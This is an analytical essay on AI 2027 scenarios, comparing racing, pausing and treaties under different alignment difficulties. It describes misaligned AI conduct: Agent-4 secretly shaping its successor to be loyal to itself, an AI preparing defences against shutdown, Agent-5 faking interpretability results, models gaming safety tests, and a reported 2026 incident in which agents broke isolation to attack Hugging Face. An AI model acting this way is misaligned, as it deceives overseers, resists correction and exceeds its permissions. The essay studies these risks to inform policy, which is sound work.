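Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that in the race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. But the scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he thinks that with such technology it should be much harder to wipe out humanity with a virus in 2030.

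He takes the bioweapon as his main example. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it another 1.5-fold. Together these would cut the spread about 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that read the genetic sequence of unknown viruses in the air would also make a silent release difficult. Even an imperfect defence might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose, if there was a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

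He makes similar arguments about software and persuasion. A superhuman bug-finder helps the attacker if only the attacker has one, but if such tools are widely available, developers can find the bugs before they release the code. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could have a slightly weaker AI of her own to point out the tricks.

Buterin acknowledges that these defences work only if the leading AI does not control all the authorities in charge of physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control what people read so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. In the scenario, all of these conditions have probably failed well before 2030. The AI advises the government, helps to run the economy and has merged with its Chinese rival, so it would also design defences such as air filters. Buterin's argument is strong against the bioweapon, but Lifland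 already treats the bioweapon as replaceable and puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. To change the outcome, other parties would need strong AI of their own during 2027.

Alexander does not expect them to have it, though he was not replying to Buterin. He says open models are a year or two behind the leading companies and assumes they will stay there. If the intelligence explosion also takes a year or two, open models will be only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 when the leaders pass human level, and they could not check a superintelligence.

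Buterin accepts the reasoning but not the premise. He writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He and Lifland therefore agree on what follows from a fast takeoff, but disagree about how long a takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the others are. Suppose a defender's AI is 18 months behind the leader's and, for simplicity, that progress during takeoff is even. In a one-year takeoff, the leader reaches superintelligence before the defender has automated its research. In a two-year takeoff, Lifland's median, the defender is a quarter of the way to superintelligence when the leader gets there. In a ten-year takeoff, close to his 80th percentile, the defender is 85% of the way and has had years to install filters and repair software. Lifland's own forecast therefore gives Buterin's world a sizeable chance, though less than an even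 one.

Buterin still wants superintelligence to arrive later, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced chips, and he supports transparency rules for AI companies. But he thinks restricting open models and racing to beat China both become riskier, because each helps one actor get far ahead, and a dominant AI that turned out to be misaligned would then face no opposition. He warns that his arguments are also speculative.

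If he is right that being first need not be decisive, most of the case for racing disappears. America might still want to lead for commercial or military reasons, as it does in other technologies, but those would hardly justify spending trillions of dollars or accepting a higher risk of losing control. Preparation would still be needed and would expand to include clean air, secure software and AI that works for the defender.

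Using up the lead on a pause would become easier to justify. A front-runner that fell behind for a few months would no longer lose everything, so it could pause for longer than its lead lasts. But its rivals would keep building, and its pause would not protect anyone from a misaligned system made elsewhere unless defences were good enough to contain it.

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty assumes that a lead of a few months is decisive. If it is not, countries would gain less by cheating and inspectors would not need to catch as much of it, at least until enough computing power had built up under the treaty to make a later takeoff very fast. But governments that no longer feared coming second would also have less reason to sign, so the overall effect on a treaty is hard to predict.

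## How hard alignment is

A country that reaches superintelligence first gains little if it cannot control what it has built. The earlier calculation assumed that alignment takes about six months of work. Nobody knows the real figure, and the narratives differ on it far more than on dates.

### What the two endings share

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits its written rules for the model and retrains the model a little. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. Its main task is now research towards its successor, Agent-5, which it designs with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

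Agent-4 therefore takes about a month to solve its own alignment problem, which is how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, which comes to about 1.5 million researcher-years in that month. OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers on the project, along with many copies of Agent-3. Those copies can run experiments quickly, but the humans cannot rely on them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Agent-4 needs to hide little of its work, because the research that would make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 is almost the same as the research that would make Agent-5 follow OpenBrain's rules.

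OpenBrain solves the alignment problem within months in the slowdown ending too. Lifland told AXRP that the company switches to a safer way of developing AI and ends up with systems that are probably aligned. It doesn't have enough time to be sure, but the systems do turn out to be aligned.

The team wrote the second ending from "roughly the same premises" as the first, so in both, alignment must be too hard for quick fixes but easy enough to solve with a few months of serious work. In the earlier calculation, racing leaves two months for safety work and spending the lead leaves five, so the vote changes the outcome only if the work takes between two and five months. The chance of that peaks at about 33%, when m, the difficulty of alignment, is a little over three months, so the vote is less decisive than the plot makes it look. If alignment is much easier, both choices usually end well,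 and if it is much harder, both usually end badly.

### The ending the team could not write

Lifland says the team tried "for a while" to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic. If the safety work took a long time, he says, a rival a few months behind would also have to stop, and the team found the geopolitical assumptions needed for that very hard to make. He adds that even in the published ending, the developers had too little leeway to be confident that things would go well.

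The failed search for a plausible story shows how the policy advice depends on the difficulty of alignment. Once the writers assumed that alignment takes years, a short lead no longer gave them enough time to avert disaster, and they had to add a deal with China. But three or four writers failing to find a plausible story does not prove that none exists. AI 2040, which the same group published fifteen months later, tells one by stipulating a wise American government.

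Max Harms, whose essay for MIRI calls the race ending the only realistic one, finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. He grants that the authors did not mean it to be realistic. His objections concern several different things:

- Agent-4 would prepare for a shutdown. He expects it to gain control of its own servers and set up responses that trigger if OpenBrain turns it off. If a scandal exposed it, countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might offer to host it.
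- Leaders would misread the problem. He expects Trump and Xi to ask for better oversight, as they would with human subordinates, and not to see that they need a fundamentally different kind of mind.
- Pauses would leak. If one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it, and if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. He also expects both governments to do secret research.
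- American politics would intrude. He thinks Trump would try for a third term, and that the resulting split could break the cooperation.

Only the first of these is about alignment itself. Harms adds the technical point that when developers start choosing agents that seem safe, they also select for agents that are good at seeming safe. He approves of the methods in the slowdown ending, such as keeping the AI's reasoning in readable text and not training on it directly, so his scepticism is mostly about whether people would cooperate for long enough. He concludes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work and that it would be extremely hard to get.

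### Where the recommendation flips

The table repeats the earlier calculation for three levels of difficulty, again with a three-month lead and a 30% chance that a deal holds.

| Policy | m = 2 months | m = 6 months | m = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| Spend the lead | 92% | 57% | 19% |
| Deal | 74% | 50% | 35% |

Spending the lead is the best policy until m reaches about 8.4 months, and the deal is best beyond that. Among cases in which two months of work are not enough, the deal averts failure in about 30% whether m is 2, 6 or 24, because a decade is almost always long enough if the deal holds. The three extra months from spending the lead avert failure in 78% of these cases when m is 2, 39% when m is 6 and only 12% when m is 24.

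This also explains how Harms can call a moratorium extremely hard and still prefer it. With m = 24, a deal is better than using a three-month lead if it has more than a 12% chance of holding.

Racing is the best policy only if the danger is small, even with some credit for beating China, which the formula leaves out. If m is half a month, racing succeeds 98% of the time, so a slower policy can add at most two percentage points. Someone who thinks a pause would do more harm than that, because China might win or useful products would arrive later, will choose to race. Only evidence about alignment could change her mind, not a longer lead or better verification technology.

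Others think alignment is risky but consider a rival's victory worse. An extreme version of this view treats a Chinese superintelligence as a total loss, just like a misaligned one, so the only good outcome is an aligned American superintelligence. The table gives the chance of that outcome if America uses its whole lead on safety work and then has an even chance of finishing first. The even odds are invented.

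| Policy | m = 2 months | m = 6 months | m = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| Spend the lead, then an even chance of finishing first | 46% | 28% | 9% |

Racing is clearly better when alignment is easy, the two policies tie at six months, and pausing is slightly better at 24 months. If an aligned Chinese superintelligence counts as half as good as an American one, and China is as likely as America to align its system, pausing is better at all three levels of difficulty. The case for racing thus depends on both rating a Chinese victory very low and thinking alignment is fairly likely to succeed.

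Kokotajlo makes a related point in the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox. Nuclear weapons mainly endanger the enemy, and an accident with one's own is extremely unlikely, but he thinks AI built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on its makers. Comparing superintelligence to the bomb therefore supports racing only if alignment is easy enough for the owner to keep control. In AI 2027, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause in November 2027, after his own researchers frighten him with a case for misalignment. The American President turns him down because America is winning.

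### How much time each side asks for

Few people in this debate state a figure for the difficulty of alignment, but the time they ask for implies one. Kokotajlo's 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A suggests a common standard of an 85% chance of success. If each side wants those odds and has two months of takeoff plus the delay it proposes, the formula gives the difficulty at which that much time would be just enough.

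| Position | Months of safety work | Implied difficulty (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The slowdown ending of AI 2027 | 5 | 2.6 months |
| Aschenbrenner's six-month delay | 8 | 4.2 months |
| AI 2040's ten-year delay | 122 | about 5 years |
| A delay of 25 years | 302 | about 13 years |

The first row shows how hard alignment can be for the plot to work, not how hard the team believes it is, since they call the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. Aschenbrenner would also prefer a lead longer than six months if America can get one. Even so, the implied difficulties differ by a factor of about 60, while plausible estimates of the lead differ by far less.

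Part of the gap arises because a month of safety work can contain very different amounts of research. Aschenbrenner is confident that automated researchers can do most of the work during takeoff, and Kokotajlo also expects AI to do most of it. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed and honestly trying to help, could solve the problem in a few years.

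The two men differ mainly on how soon anyone can trust such researchers. Kokotajlo expects this to take longer than a few months, partly because most things do. He also argues that a misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its goals until it no longer needs to. Developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design, and these delays add up. Safety may also unavoidably require extra time or computing power, as seat belts add to the price of a car.

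That last remark is the weakest of his reasons, since the dispute is about what happens when a million researcher-years fit into a month. The argument about hidden failures is much stronger. Extra researchers can run more experiments, but they cannot learn from a failure that no experiment reveals. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has plenty of labour but too few people who can judge the results. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo expects a race to produce progress that is too fast and systems whose work is too complex for humans to understand.

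Someone who accepts this argument would put m much higher than Aschenbrenner does, but could not say how much higher. Kokotajlo himself is not sure that a decade is enough. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time, which is a forecast about politics as well as science.

### Ten years or much longer

Plan A may be too short if alignment takes longer than a decade. Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 prefer Plan S or something stricter. One favours either trying to gain more than 25 years or limiting computing power instead of algorithms. Another suspects the underlying disagreement is about alignment, and says we could be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. A third puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading companies continue roughly as they have, and would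 welcome any delay that leaves time for an unforeseen rescue.

The calculation supports them only if alignment is very hard. Suppose that a deal of either length has a 30% chance of holding.

| Difficulty (m) | Ten-year deal | 25-year deal | Chance of holding at which the 25-year deal only ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| 10 years | 20% | 29% | 21% |
| 30 years | 9% | 17% | 15% |

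If m is two years, the extra 15 years add almost nothing. If it is ten years or more, they add a lot, but a longer deal has more time to break down. The Plan A team, as reported earlier, estimates a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, about 52% of deals would last ten years and only 20% would last 25. A 30% chance for the shorter deal would then mean about 11% for the longer one, and the ten-year deal would be better however hard alignment is.

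This result depends on treating a deal that fails early as worthless. A 25-year deal that collapses after fifteen years has still provided more time than the shorter deal ever could. The comparison therefore depends on how much safety work gets done before a breakdown, and the two camps disagree about what that work requires. In the same discussion, a defender of Plan A argues that people who neither improve AI during a deal nor use it heavily for research get much less out of the time. The participant who gave the 98% figure thinks that the most promising alignment research needs hardly any computing power and will not need it for decades. On that view, the growth in computing power that Plan A permits only adds to the danger.

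One participant who favored a long delay proposed making it last by having the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of their AI chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart at once if the deal collapsed. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little under Plan A, might gain a decisive advantage in a world with far fewer chips. The participant thought it more than 70% likely that spies would discover such a project, and added that its chips would probably wear out in about five years.

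A second proposal is to use the time to make people smarter. The participant who made the comparison with the ancient Greeks argued that a much more intelligent population would find options that nobody sees today. An author answered that raising a population's intelligence that far would take at least 30 years and probably more than 60. The author also doubted that it would help, because many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

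Plan A and Plan S, a global shutdown, are more alike than their lengths suggest. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Under Plan A, AI matches top human experts by the mid-2030s, and development then stops until researchers are confident enough to continue. Under Plan S, it stops much earlier. If developers can keep expert-level AI under control, pausing at that level gives them a huge research workforce. If they cannot, ten years of caution end in the disaster that the plan was meant to prevent. The case for Plan A therefore depends on showing that controlling expert-level AI is much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

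### What the incidents of 2026 can show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

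Two weeks after the break-in, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo about the optimistic view that OpenAI would learn from the incident and make a repeat much less likely, and that developers could keep fixing problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo replied that this works only for problems that become visible. The agents at OpenAI left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read afterwards, but a more capable system with something to hide might leave none.

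The incident is strong evidence that current training can produce large numbers of agents that break rules together in pursuit of a score. It is weak evidence of hidden long-term goals, since an interest in the scoring explains what METR found. It is also little help in predicting how the problem changes with ability. If the agents misunderstood the limits of their task, smarter ones may make that mistake less often, but if they knowingly ignored the limits, smarter ones will be better at avoiding detection.

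Good safety results are harder to extend to more capable systems than bad results are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new models are misaligned and that aligned models always pass a safety test. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment from 50% to 9%. If a more capable model can recognise the test and the detection rate falls to 10%, the same pass cuts it only to 47%. In a fictional example from AI 2027, Agent-5 builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every trial but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

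The same limit applies to a company's rating of its own model's risk, to the extent that the rating rests on the model's behavior in tests. It also applies to demonstrations that AI can do alignment research. These can show that a system solves problems whose answers people can check, which would support Aschenbrenner's argument, but the dangerous part of the work is the part people can no longer check. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as a reliable reading of its internals, would carry over better, but the methods in the early chapters of AI 2027 cannot provide it.

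Governments may therefore have to choose a policy before they know how hard alignment is. If the three difficulties in the first table are equally likely, racing succeeds 33% of the time, spending the lead 56% and the deal 53%. The deal would do better than spending the lead if its chance of holding rose from 30% to about 34%. A small improvement in verification could matter more to a government than any safety result it is likely to see before it has to choose.
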